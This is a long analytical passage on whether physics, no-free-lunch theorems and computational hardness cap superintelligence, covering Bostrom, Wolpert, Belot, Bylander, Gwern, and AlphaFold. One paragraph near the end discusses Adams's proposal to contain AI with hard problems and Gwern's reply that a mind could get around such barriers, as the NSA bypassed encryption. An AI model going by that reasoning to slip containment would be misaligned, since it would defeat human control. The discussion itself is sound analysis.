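Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system could greatly exceed human intelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, notes on his book, quotes his example of a simulated human brain running a million times faster than a biological one, which could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and excels at problems they can divide into parts and check separately. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, but isn't necessarily faster at the work they can do. Bostrom compares the gap between it and humans to the gap between humans and other animals.

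Grace suspects that the collective form reduces to speed, because one fast mind could do the work of many slow ones, one task after another, with less trouble communicating. Groups benefit from members who know different things and approach problems differently, but Grace answers that a fast mind could vary its approach too.

Reducing quality to speed is harder. Bostrom thinks that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others, so all three have the same "indirect reach". A simulated brain that does a thousand years of thinking every day might design a better mind. But it would have to find the design first, and Levin's search gives an idea of how long that could take. Suppose a mind lacks an idea that takes 100 bits to write down, and can find it only by blindly trying about 10³⁰ candidates. Thinking a million times faster helps as much as knowing 20 of the 100 bits,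 because 2²⁰ is about a million. Having a billion copies divide the work perfectly helps as much as knowing another 30. If the original mind needed one second per candidate, the search could still take 36 million years.

Real thinkers seldom search blindly. They use partial successes to decide where to look next, which makes speed much more useful than it is in a blind search. So enough speed can probably make up for lower quality of thought on problems that allow partial success, but on other problems a better starting point can help more than any achievable speed or number of copies.

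Human societies already work somewhat like Bostrom's collective form. Griffiths describes writing, teaching and the division of labour as ways around the limits of one life and one brain. A Go player can study games from earlier generations, and specialists can learn from more data in one field than a generalist could. Hassabis mentioned the 747 as a human achievement, but no single engineer could have designed every part of one. What one person can do without tools is therefore a poor guide to the human ceiling.

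But adding people doesn't raise it in proportion. Grace notes that companies and governments react more slowly than their own members. In the comments below Grace's guide, a researcher says experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, became "insanely hard" within a few years because people had already done the easy ones. This is only an anecdote, but the same could happen to a collective of machines. Machines can also use the books and instruments people have made, and much of a language model's knowledge comes from human writing.

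### Energy, light and chaos

Other limits come from physics and apply to every design. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. *Variational Principle of Least Psychomotor Action* notes that this minimum applies equally to brains and computers. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so a 20-watt brain could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

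*Artificial Stupidity* cites Bostrom's upper estimate of 10¹⁷ operations per second for the brain. Even at that rate, the brain would have enough energy to erase almost 70,000 bits per operation at Landauer's minimum energy per bit, so it probably works far above that minimum. A data centre using a gigawatt at the same temperature could erase 50 million times as many bits as the brain. Landauer's bound therefore applies to both, but the number of bits each can erase depends on its power supply. The bound applies only to erasure, which computers could in principle avoid by making every step reversible.

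The speed of light forces a trade-off between size and speed. Light takes about 3 microseconds to cross a data centre one kilometre wide, while the fastest nerve signals take over a millisecond to cross a brain, so the data centre can be both much bigger and much quicker than the brain. A signal would take more than 40 milliseconds to cross a computer the size of the Earth, so the computer could not react as a whole any faster than that, although its parts could.

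Seth Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* calculates that the universe can have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations so far. That is too few to have tried every string of 400 bits, or about 50 characters. No physical mind could therefore complete the 10³⁰⁰ steps that Hutter's algorithm might need to find a 1,000-bit proof.

Chaos limits prediction in a different way, because small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially until the forecast is useless. If errors double every two days, measuring everything a thousand times more precisely extends useful forecasts by only about 20 days, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. The atmosphere may be even harder to predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in its smallest swirls grow fastest, so even very precise measurements might not extend weather forecasts beyond a few weeks.

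Chaos limits forecasting more than it limits control. Some fighter aircraft are so unstable that no pilot could fly them unaided, but their computers correct small errors many times a second, before they grow. A faster mind could do the same for other systems that change too quickly for people to control.

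## Do the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a general learner?

The no-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results that hold even for a learner with unlimited energy, memory and time. LeCun and the AI researcher François Chollet have both cited them to argue that no intelligence can be completely general.

The best-known no-free-lunch theorem about learning comes from David Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). A learner sees some examples with their correct labels and has to label the rest. Wolpert scored it only on examples it had not seen and counted every wrong label as equally bad. He averaged the score over all possible ways of labelling the examples, giving each the same weight. Every learner does equally well on this average, and with two possible labels each is right half the time.

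Cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learning methods, sets aside part of the data, tests each method on it and keeps the one with the fewest errors. According to Wolpert, "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the method with the most errors, does just as well on average.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose someone has tried six kinds and found none tasty. The remaining two are both hot and bright, and only one is smelly. It could be that neither is tasty, both are, only the smelly one is, or only the other one is. Any prediction about the two bowls is completely right in one of these cases, half right in two, and completely wrong in one. Averaged over these four cases, every prediction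 is right half the time, so finding that six kinds taste bad gives no reason to expect that a seventh will too.

Now suppose that simpler rules deserve more weight. "No oats are tasty" mentions no features and gets a weight of 1/2. "Only hot, bright oats are tasty" mentions two and gets 1/4. The other two rules mention all three features and get 1/8 each. Predicting that neither bowl is tasty is now right 62.5% of the time on average, because it is right about both bowls with weight 1/2 and about one bowl with a combined weight of 1/4. Predicting that both are tasty is right only 37.5% of the time, and the other two predictions stay at 50%. These weights are illustrative, but nearly any others would also break the tie, which holds only if each untried bowl is exactly as likely to be tasty as not.

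The scoring rule also matters. If learners can answer with a probability and the penalty is the square of the error, always answering 50% gives a penalty of 0.25 per bowl. A confident yes or no gives an average penalty of 0.5, even when all four cases count equally.

In 1997, Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem about search, in which a program looks for the best of a finite number of options by examining them one at a time. All search methods that never examine an option twice do equally well after examining the same number of options, if their results are averaged evenly over all ways of assigning values to the options. For example, with four options, each high or low, any method that examines two of them finds a high one in 12 of the 16 possible ways of assigning the values. A method that moves toward higher values does no better on average than one that moves toward lower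 values. The ban on revisiting options corresponds to scoring a learner only on unseen examples, according to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020).

### Averaging over worlds without patterns

An even average amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything, even though it sounds neutral. If all four cases are equally likely, the two untried bowls are like two fair coin flips, whatever happened with the first six. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) give the example of a million 1s in a row. Under an even average, the next digit would still be as likely to be 0 as 1.

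Wolpert was aware of this. He wrote that he was claiming only that nobody can prove one algorithm better than another without assuming something about the world, not that all algorithms are equivalent in practice. In his view, anyone who uses a particular algorithm has to show that the real world favours it. He also argued that equal weights are typical, because among all possible weightings, as many favour algorithm A over B as B over A. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that counting all weightings evenly needs a justification too, and they think it is up to Wolpert to provide one.

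They accept a weaker conclusion that does not rely on averaging over situations. For every learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. So every such learner has an inductive bias, and the bias will sometimes be wrong. They add that many standard methods take the bias as a separate input. The user supplies a set of candidate rules along with the data, and one can then prove that the method does nearly as well as the best rule in the set.

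For Wolpert's average to hold, a learner that does well on problems with patterns must do worse than chance on others, but only very slightly. Consider all problems with 1,000 yes-or-no labels. At most about two in 10³⁰ of them have a description even 100 bits shorter than the list of labels, because there are too few short descriptions. Even if a learner got every one of those problems right, its average accuracy on the others would have to fall below 50% by less than one part in 10³⁰. No real learner could be that good, but that is because several simple rules often fit the same examples, not because of Wolpert's theorem.

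### Proteins and laundry

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem against definitions of artificial general intelligence that cover every computable task. They argue that this goal is not feasible because no algorithm works best on every problem. They also argue that if a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them. They conclude that AI should specialise, with different systems for folding proteins and folding laundry, for example.

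The argument about energy is separate from Wolpert's theorem, which would still hold if energy were unlimited. The theorem also doesn't favour specialists. Averaged over all possible labellings, a protein-folding program is right half the time, like every other program. Preferring it requires caring about some problems more than others, and protein folding and laundry both belong to the tiny minority of problems with patterns. The theorem doesn't imply that a learner must get worse at one as it gets better at the other.

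The argument about divided resources is better, and it is partly right when the budget is fixed. Suppose ten tasks all require one shared skill, which takes 100 units of resources to learn, and each task also requires skills of its own. With 1,000 units, a generalist can learn the shared skill and have 90 units left for each task. A specialist with the same budget has 900 left for its only task, so it will probably do better on that task. But if ten specialists divide the 1,000 units equally, each uses all 100 of its units on the shared skill and has none left for the skills specific to its task. Real tasks can also interfere with one another. Goldfeder and colleagues mention that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they compete for the same parts of a network.

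The step to infinitely many tasks is less convincing, because a learner doesn't have to set anything aside for a task before meeting it. A laptop can run any of infinitely many programs without reserving memory for each. Any mind also meets only finitely many tasks.

Goldfeder and colleagues also concede that a generalist might match a specialist if it specialised internally, for example by sending each request to a dedicated part of the network, as some large models do. This removes most of the supposed ceiling. Picking one of a million dedicated parts requires only about 20 bits of information, so a big enough system could contain both the protein specialist and the laundry specialist and lose little at either job, though the extra memory would cost money.

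Their main example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program designed and trained to predict protein structures. It is good evidence that specialising can work, but the example doesn't compare it with a generalist that had the same budget, so it doesn't show how much performance a system loses by being general. Wolpert's theorem is about the *method of learning*, and the example also leaves open whether that has to be specialised, since people can use one general method to train many specialised systems.

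Goldfeder and colleagues instead propose the goal of "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which is also very broad. Such a system could learn to beat people at anything people can do, and learn useful tasks that people can't. Hassabis would probably call that general.

### How simple are real problems?

The fact that all learners perform equally well on average across all possible problems matters little if the problems people care about have patterns and one learner can find those patterns in many fields. Goldblum and colleagues tested both conditions.

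They began by compressing two standard datasets with an ordinary compression program. A set of Amazon reviews shrank to 393 megabytes and a set of speech recordings to 8.4 gigabytes, including the program needed to unpack them. When they shuffled the data first, the files shrank only to 837 megabytes and 9.7 gigabytes, so much of the saving came from the order of the data. A file picked at random from all possible files the size of the review dataset would have less than a 1 in 10 to the power of a billion chance of compressing this well.

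Wolpert's theorem is about labels, however, so a second test is more relevant. A network that predicts labels well can be used to store them, by keeping the network and a list of corrections to its predictions. This took much less space than the plain list of labels for most of the data tables tested and for two sets of labelled photographs. Random labels could almost never be compressed this much.

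Goldblum and colleagues then tested convolutional networks on data unlike the images they were designed for. Engineers had built in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that the same small pattern can appear anywhere. The researchers took tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts and turned each row into a picture, with one pixel per column, so that neighbouring pixels were unrelated. The networks still predicted well. The researchers attribute this to a general bias towards simple rules. In support, they calculated an upper limit on each network's error on new data, using its training error and the size of the trained network when compressed. This limit was close to the actual error.

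Language models have a similar bias. The probability GPT-3 gave a number sequence fell exponentially with the length of the formula needed to generate it, and the largest version of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more than the smallest did.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the networks' design. Goldblum and colleagues measured the complexity of sequences of 100 binary digits by the length of the shortest block that produces them when repeated. Random sequences averaged 98.36, those from untrained GPT-2 networks about 98.00, and those from trained ones between 46 and 61. With 100,000 sequences from each source, the difference between random and untrained is certainly real but tiny. On this measure, nearly all of the bias towards simplicity comes from training on human text, though the researchers emphasise that even untrained networks have it.

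Another of their experiments bears on whether a single system has to sacrifice performance for breadth. GoogLeNet, a small image network, does well on the small CIFAR photo datasets, while ViT, a larger transformer, does better on the much bigger ImageNet. The team blended the two networks' outputs and added a penalty for relying on ViT.

| Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
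| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Both combined | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The combination loses three points on one test and essentially nothing on the other two. It is also internally specialised, since it contains both networks and has to run both.

Choosing the right learner for a problem also needs little data. Suppose a developer tests 100 million models on 20,000 examples held back from training and keeps the best one. With 99% probability, its accuracy on new examples will be at most about 2.4 percentage points below its test score (the paper gives a looser bound of 3.4 points). The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, though training 100 million models would be extremely expensive.

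Researchers collect data when they expect to learn something from it, so patternless problems rarely end up in a benchmark. The datasets in these experiments are therefore not a random sample of the world's problems. Goldblum and colleagues admit that nobody can prove mathematically what real-world data are like. Some useful facts certainly have no pattern. For example, no mind of any kind can work out a stranger's telephone number from other people's numbers, so it has to look the number up.

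### Betting on simplicity

Occam's razor is the preference for simple explanations. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) applied it by giving each possible labelling a weight that shrinks as its shortest description gets longer, much as Legg and Hutter did with environments. They proved that some learner then beats chance, but they call this result "extremely weak" because the learner's advantage may be very small.

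Their other, more impressive result concerns a learner that always picks the simplest rule consistent with its training examples. If the shortest description of the true rule is K bits long, and the learner sees a small random part of a large set of examples, its error rate on the rest is at most roughly 2K divided by the number of training examples, leaving out some constants. For a 500-bit rule and 100,000 training examples, this bound is about 1%. It holds for every rule of that length, whatever its subject.

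The examples do have to be varied. Lattimore and Hutter imagine 16 binary inputs, from 0000 to 1111, each labeled with its first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight finds that every label is 0, concludes that all labels are 0, and gets the other eight wrong. Choosing the examples at random would usually avoid this.

No program can find the simplest rule in every case, so real learners have to approximate. Which rule is simplest also depends on the description language, as simplicity does in Legg and Hutter's measure, but this matters less here because enough training examples will make up for the difference. A deeper difficulty, for humans as well as machines, is that the world might not stay simple. Simple rules have worked well so far, but that is a reason to trust them tomorrow only if the future resembles the past, which David Hume doubted in the eighteenth century.

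### Better learners but no best one

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot 2020) proves several results that need no weights. It uses Legg's setting, in which a learner counts as having learned an endless sequence of 0s and 1s if, from some point on, it guesses every next digit correctly.

Suppose a learner makes its last mistake on some sequence at the 50th digit. Every later digit matches the learner's guess, so the first 50 digits determine the rest. The same is true wherever the last mistake falls, so a finite beginning determines each sequence the learner can learn. We can put all finite beginnings in a numbered list, so we can also list all of these sequences.

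But nobody can list all endless sequences, as Georg Cantor showed in 1891 with his diagonal argument. Given any numbered list of them, you can build a new sequence that differs from sequence 1 in its first digit, from sequence 2 in its second digit, and so on. The new sequence differs from every sequence on the list in at least one place, so the list is incomplete. Since the sequences that a learner can learn do fit on a list, it must fail on far more sequences than it learns. Legg's method of defeating a predictor, by always making the next digit the opposite of its guess, is closely related to Cantor's.

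This sounds worse than it is. Computer programs also fit on a numbered list, so nearly all endless sequences are ones that no computer could produce. Among the sequences a computer could produce, a computable learner learns infinitely many and fails on infinitely many, and both kinds can be put on a numbered list. Belot shows that failures still predominate in a more technical sense. The same is true if a learner may keep making mistakes, as long as they make up a smaller and smaller share of its guesses.

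Some learners are better than others in this setting, contrary to the popular version of the no-free-lunch theorem, which says that all learners are equal. For any learner and any list of sequences, Belot describes a better learner, which learns everything the first one does and every sequence on the list. It starts by copying the first learner's guesses. When it makes a mistake, it switches to the first sequence on the list that fits the data so far, and when that leads to a mistake, it switches back. If either method would eventually stop making mistakes on a sequence, the combined learner does too, because it keeps switching until it is using a method that makes no more mistakes. One can then improve the combined learner in the same way, without end. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already concluded that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine".

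Other pairs of learners never learn the same sequence. For example, every learner has what Belot calls an evil twin, which always guesses the opposite. One of the two might be an excellent learner and the other hopeless, but we can't tell which without knowing what sort of sequences they will meet.

### Errors by construction

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, apply the diagonal argument to language models. They imagine numbered lists of models and questions, and define the correct answer to each question as something other than what the model with the same number answers. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong. They conclude that false output is inevitable for any architecture and any amount of training.

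The proof works if a computer can generate the list of models, but its "correct" answers are artificial. If question 7 is about the capital of France and model 7 answers "Paris", the definition makes "Paris" wrong. So the proof doesn't show how often models make mistakes on questions that people ask. A program can compute these artificial answers, so some program that isn't on the list gets every question right, which is Putnam's conclusion again.

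Mohsin and colleagues add that each model fails on infinitely many questions, but their proof doesn't show this. It assigns question k to model k mod (k + 1), the remainder after dividing k by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so each model comes up only once. The theorem is still true. Assigning the questions to models in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 4, and so on fixes the proof, because each model then comes up infinitely many times.

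Another of their theorems is about a real question, namely whether a given program will ever stop running. Turing proved that no algorithm can answer this correctly for all programs. So a computable model that always answers yes or no must be wrong infinitely often. If it made only finitely many mistakes, someone could list those cases with the correct answers, use the model for everything else, and have the algorithm that Turing ruled out. A model could instead answer only when it had found a valid proof. It would then never be wrong about this, but there would always be programs it could not settle.

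### Do people escape?

Belot's results apply to any rule that turns past digits into a guess, including rules that no computer could follow. So they would apply to people even if Penrose were right that human thinking isn't computable. The theorem about programs that stop, however, applies to people only if a computer could in principle simulate them.

The theorems are about fixed rules for getting from data to conclusions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald suggest that everyday or scientific reasoning may be an exception, because it may be too informal to count as such a rule. But informality doesn't help in Wolpert's setting. If the two untried bowls of oatmeal really are like fair coin flips, a wise cook can't predict them any better than a formula can. Either the cook or a machine could do better by asking someone who has eaten from the bowls.

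LeCun is right that no learner, brain or machine, is best at everything. But the theorems don't show that one kind of mind is more capable than another. For any two designs, one may learn everything the other can and more, or each may learn things that the other can't, and we can only tell which by examining the designs. Even in the second case, each learner can go beyond its own limits by using the other. Belot's switching trick works for any two learners, so a machine that could run a faithful copy of a human learner beside its own program could learn whatever either of them can, though it would need more computing and make some extra mistakes. People can do much the same by trusting a machine's predictions when their own keep failing.

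## Does the hardness of planning and inference cap every mind equally?

The no-free-lunch theorems limit what a learner can conclude from data, but a mind that knows every relevant fact and rule can still fail because working out what follows from them takes too long. Theorists have proved that planning and reasoning from evidence are hard in this way. The proofs apply whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, so they may be the best argument available for a ceiling that all minds share.

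### Planning with complete knowledge

STRIPS, a 1971 notation for planning problems, describes a situation by a finite list of facts, each true or false, such as "the door is open". An action has preconditions, which must hold for the action to be possible, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The planner knows the starting situation, the goal and exactly what each action does. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. This is true even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects.

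Planning is hard partly because plans can be very long. With n facts there are 2ⁿ possible situations, and a plan may have to pass through a huge number of them. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, moving a tower of 64 discs takes at least 2⁶⁴ − 1 moves, or more than 500 billion years at one move per second. No mind could finish that plan, although a child can learn the rule for choosing each move.

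Memory is less of an obstacle. To check whether a plan of about a million steps exists, a program can try every situation as the halfway point, then check each half the same way until it gets down to single actions. That takes about 20 halvings, so the program only has to store about 20 situations at once, but it may have to try an astronomical number of them.

Bylander also considered actions that can make facts true but never false. The shortest plan is then no longer than the list of facts, but deciding whether a plan exists is still NP-complete (in NP, and NP-hard). The proof translates a known NP-complete problem, called 3SAT, into a planning problem. An example of 3SAT is a host deciding whom to invite to a dinner. Each of the host's friends has up to three wishes, such as "invite Ann", "invite Bob" or "don't invite Carla", and the problem is to decide whether the host can grant every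 friend at least one wish.

The planning version of this problem gives each possible guest two facts, "invited" and "turned away", both false at first. One action makes "invited" true if "turned away" is false, and another does the reverse, so the planner can never do both. Each friend has a fact "satisfied", and each of the friend's wishes has an action that makes this fact true once the host has granted that wish. The goal is to satisfy all the friends. A plan exists exactly when a suitable guest list does. With 100 possible guests and 400 friends there are at most 1,400 actions, so the conversion is quick. A planner that was fast on every planning problem would therefore give a fast way to solve 3SAT, and with it every other problem in NP.

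Finding a good plan can be much easier than finding the best one. Finding the shortest plan for rearranging stacks of toy blocks, moving one block at a time, is NP-hard. But anyone can put the misplaced blocks on the table and then build the new stacks from the bottom up. This moves each misplaced block at most twice, and each has to move at least once, so the plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest.

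### Planning without seeing everything

Real planners seldom know the whole situation. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) studied planning problems in which the results of actions are uncertain but their probabilities are known. If the planner can always see which state it is in, finding the best policy takes only polynomial time in the number of states. If it gets only partial clues about the state, the best action can depend on every clue so far. With two possible clues per step, there are more than a billion possible histories after 30 steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning with partial clues is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is limited.

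They also showed that preparing in advance most likely doesn't help. If a standard but unproved conjecture about complexity classes is true, a planner with a reasonable amount of memory couldn't quickly choose the best action in every case, even after unlimited computation beforehand. This result applies to both brains and trained networks, since both rely on such preparation.

With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can determine in every case whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. Approximating the best achievable probability is also undecidable. This is a ceiling in principle for every computable mind, though real plans have deadlines that limit the number of steps.

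Planning for a team is harder still if each member has to act on its own observations and can't share them. Finding the best joint plan then provably takes more than polynomial time in the worst case. If the members can freely share everything they see, the problem is no harder than planning for a single agent. Copies of an AI system on a fast network are closer to that than people who have to explain things to one another, so they may have an advantage in joint planning that doesn't depend on how well each copy thinks.

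### From evidence to causes

Inference is hard for similar reasons. A Bayesian network describes uncertain facts and how they depend on one another. For example, it might show that smoking makes lung disease more likely and that lung disease makes coughing more likely. Inference in such a network means working out how likely one fact is given others, such as how likely a patient who coughs is to have lung disease. Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard for Bayesian networks in general, and Dagum and Luby proved the same for approximate inference in 1993 (Huggins, *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, 2013).

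The dinner party shows why. Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether to invite each of n possible guests. The network has a node for each friend that is true exactly when the guest list meets at least one of that friend's wishes, and a final node that is true when every friend is satisfied. The probability that the final node is true equals the number of suitable guest lists divided by 2ⁿ. Anyone who could calculate this probability would know whether a suitable list exists and how many there are.

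Rough answers can be just as hard to get. Suppose there is one more coin, and the final node is true if either the extra coin is heads and every friend is satisfied, or the extra coin is tails and all the other coins are heads. Given that the final node is true, the probability that the extra coin came up heads is zero if no guest list works. If k lists work, it is k/(k + 1), which is at least a half. So an estimate that could be off by 0.2 would still solve the dinner problem.

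Dagum and Luby later found a fast approximate method for networks without extreme probabilities. If lung disease raises the chance of a cough from 20% to 80%, the chance changes by a factor of 4, which the method can handle. In the dinner network, the coins make a friend's satisfaction either certain or impossible, so the factor is infinite. Huggins concludes that determinism is "the enemy". Noisy networks, including many medical ones, may be much easier than one that encodes a logic puzzle.

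### Thirty more guests

The host could try every guest list. Each additional possible guest doubles the number of lists, so a machine a billion times faster than the host can handle only about 30 more guests, because 2³⁰ is about a billion. Someone who checks one list per second can check every list for 16 guests in a day. A machine that checks a billion per second can do the same for 46 guests, and a billion such machines can do it for 76. If the work grew only with the cube of the number of guests, a billionfold speed-up would allow a thousand times as many guests.

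Keith Adams, an investor and early member of Facebook's AI research lab, bases a general argument on this kind of growth in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. He says nobody can prove theorems about intelligence because the word has no technical meaning, whereas hardness has a precise one. He argues that a superintelligence would face intractable problems everywhere, just as people do, because hardness results apply no matter how smart the solver is. He also suggests using hard problems to build obstacles for AI, as cryptographers do for attackers.

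Cryptography is his best example. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. If no attack is better than trying them all, a machine testing a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years, so a human codebreaker and a superintelligence would both fail.

But cryptographers had to look for problems that are hard on nearly every instance, which NP-hardness does not guarantee. Adams expects hard problems to occur often enough in ordinary settings to limit AI, but he offers no evidence about how often the instances that people and machines face are hard.

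### Gwern's reply

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern had already answered similar arguments in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, including ones from the writer Ramez Naam and the technologist Nathan Myhrvold. As Gwern reconstructs them, these arguments start from the claim that most tasks an intelligent agent needs to solve are in hard classes, so any agent can solve only small ones. The best agent would therefore solve only slightly larger problems than the rest and gain only slightly larger rewards, which would have little effect in the long run. The conclusion needs every step, and Gwern thinks each is doubtful or false.

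The first step fails for many problems, because typical instances are much easier than the worst ones. Gwern mentions that people have found the shortest tour for a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 cities. In planning, one program translates problems into logical puzzles like the host's and solves those. It found a plan for a set of satellites in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, although the puzzle had almost 20 million variables. Trying every combination of just 46 variables, at a billion combinations per second, would take nearly a day. The satellite problem must have had a great deal of structure that the program could use.

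Bylander partly anticipated this. He cites evidence that NP-complete problems are hard only within narrow ranges, and his own finding that most planning problems are easy under certain assumptions about which ones occur. According to *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011), he attributes planners' practical success to methods that exploit the features of a particular domain.

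Another reply, almost as strong, is that an approximate answer is often good enough. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. But some problems are hard even to approximate, including inference in Bayesian networks. The closest vector problem is to find the point of a regular grid in many dimensions that is nearest to a given point. One of the 2026 AI results listed in Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* is that even approximate answers to this problem are hard to find when the allowed error is a factor that grows as a power of the number of dimensions.

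Gwern also points out that complexity classes ignore constant factors. The computer scientist Donald Knuth compared four programs for finding a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network. The program he expected to be fastest needed, in theory, to look at much of the data only half as often as a much older method, but it took two to three times as long. A theoretical breakthrough can also have little practical effect. In November 2026, three researchers published a new algorithm for the same problem. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the input, and its main ideas came from an AI model. Finding such an algorithm had been an open problem for decades, but the previous best method was slower only by a factor that stays below 5 for any network that could physically exist.

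On truly exponential problems, however, constant factors help much less than Gwern implies. Gwern suggests that better code and hardware could let one agent handle inputs twice or ten times as large as another's. But if the computing needed doubles with every variable, going from 46 to 92 variables takes about 70 trillion times as much. A better method helps more. If each extra variable multiplied the computing needed by 1.3 instead of 2, a machine that could handle 46 variables in a day could handle 122 in the same time.

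Agents can also change the problem. Warehouse owners put barcodes on the floor so that robots always know where they are, and makers of self-driving cars add laser sensors that a human driver could not use. This is a particularly strong objection to Adams's idea of boxing AI in with hard problems, because a hard problem restrains a mind only if the mind has no way around it. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency got round encryption by intercepting computers in the post, stealing keys and putting backdoors in software. *10 quick takes about AGI* grants that a superintelligence might be unable to break some ciphers but doubts that this would limit it much in practice.

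Gwern's last point in reply is that small advantages can have large effects. With each move, professional Go players lose about 1.2 percentage points of their chance of winning compared with the best move available. These losses add up over a game, and the best programs beat professionals almost every time. This argument is strong for direct competition, but elsewhere it conflicts with the argument about approximation. A delivery company whose routes are already within 0.05% of the shortest would gain almost nothing from a more intelligent planner. On such problems, every competent mind ends up close to a ceiling that the task sets.

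Gwern concludes that complexity classes "offer little guidance about the capabilities of humans, AIs, or other agents". One objection is that they are still evidence about difficulty. For example, sorting n items takes about n log n steps and is easy in practice, while exact simulation of quantum systems takes exponential time on ordinary computers, and large molecules are indeed hard to simulate. Results about the average difficulty of getting an approximate answer are even better evidence. It seems fair to treat a hardness result as a reason to expect difficulty, though a closer look at the actual instances can outweigh it.

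### The case of proteins

Naam listed protein folding among the problems that would hold AI back. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If each link in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, and finding the one with the lowest energy is NP-hard even in simplified models. Yet in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. Google DeepMind later released predictions for about 200 million proteins.

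Natural proteins are unlikely to be the worst cases. Many fold in well under a second, and a cell could not survive on proteins that took a billion years, so evolution has favoured chains that fold easily. AlphaFold also avoids searching for the lowest energy. Its developers trained it on the known structures of more than 100,000 proteins, and it compares each new protein with its relatives in other species. If two links touch in the folded shape, a mutation in one often occurs with a mutation in the other, so paired mutations are a strong clue to the shape.

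AlphaFold is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, and it doesn't show how folding happens. Naam was also right that exact quantum chemistry calculations remain out of reach for large molecules. But forecasts of progress on natural proteins based on NP-hardness would have been badly wrong. AlphaFold's success also counts against the idea that hardness limits all minds equally. No biologist can read a sequence of amino acids and write down the position of every atom, although the problem is equally NP-hard for biologists and for AlphaFold.

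### Proved limits and assumed ones

Most of the limits on planning and inference depend on assumptions that nobody has proved. P and PSPACE might turn out to be equal, in which case every STRIPS problem would be solvable in polynomial time. Other limits are proved. Planning without a step limit is undecidable, and planning is harder for teams that can't share what they see. Deciding who can win from a given chess position takes exponential time in the worst case when the board can be any size, though programs still play far better than people on the ordinary board.

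In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption that any method for 3SAT must, in the worst case, multiply its work by at least some fixed factor above 1 for each extra variable. Brute force doubles the work with each variable, but other methods can bring the factor as close to 1 as one likes. At a factor of 1.01, a billionfold increase in speed would allow about 2,000 more guests at the dinner, compared with 30 when the work doubles. These methods may have constant factors too large for practical use, and the refutation doesn't cover planning in general.

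The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the refutation lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. It rose to 96% in November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The theorem is about the permanent of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc, while the more familiar determinant is ad − bc. If the entries record which workers can do which jobs, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job. Computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem, so it is closely related to exact inference in Bayesian networks.

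Determinants are easy to calculate, even for large tables. By the new theorem, no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an n × n table in a number of steps bounded by a power of n. Anthropic's proof gives a minimum of 2 to the power of some constant times (log n)^(4/3). If the constant were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, a table of 1,000 rows would need at least about 3 million steps, or roughly three for each entry. The best known methods need about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. It is still unknown where the true minimum number of steps lies between these two figures.

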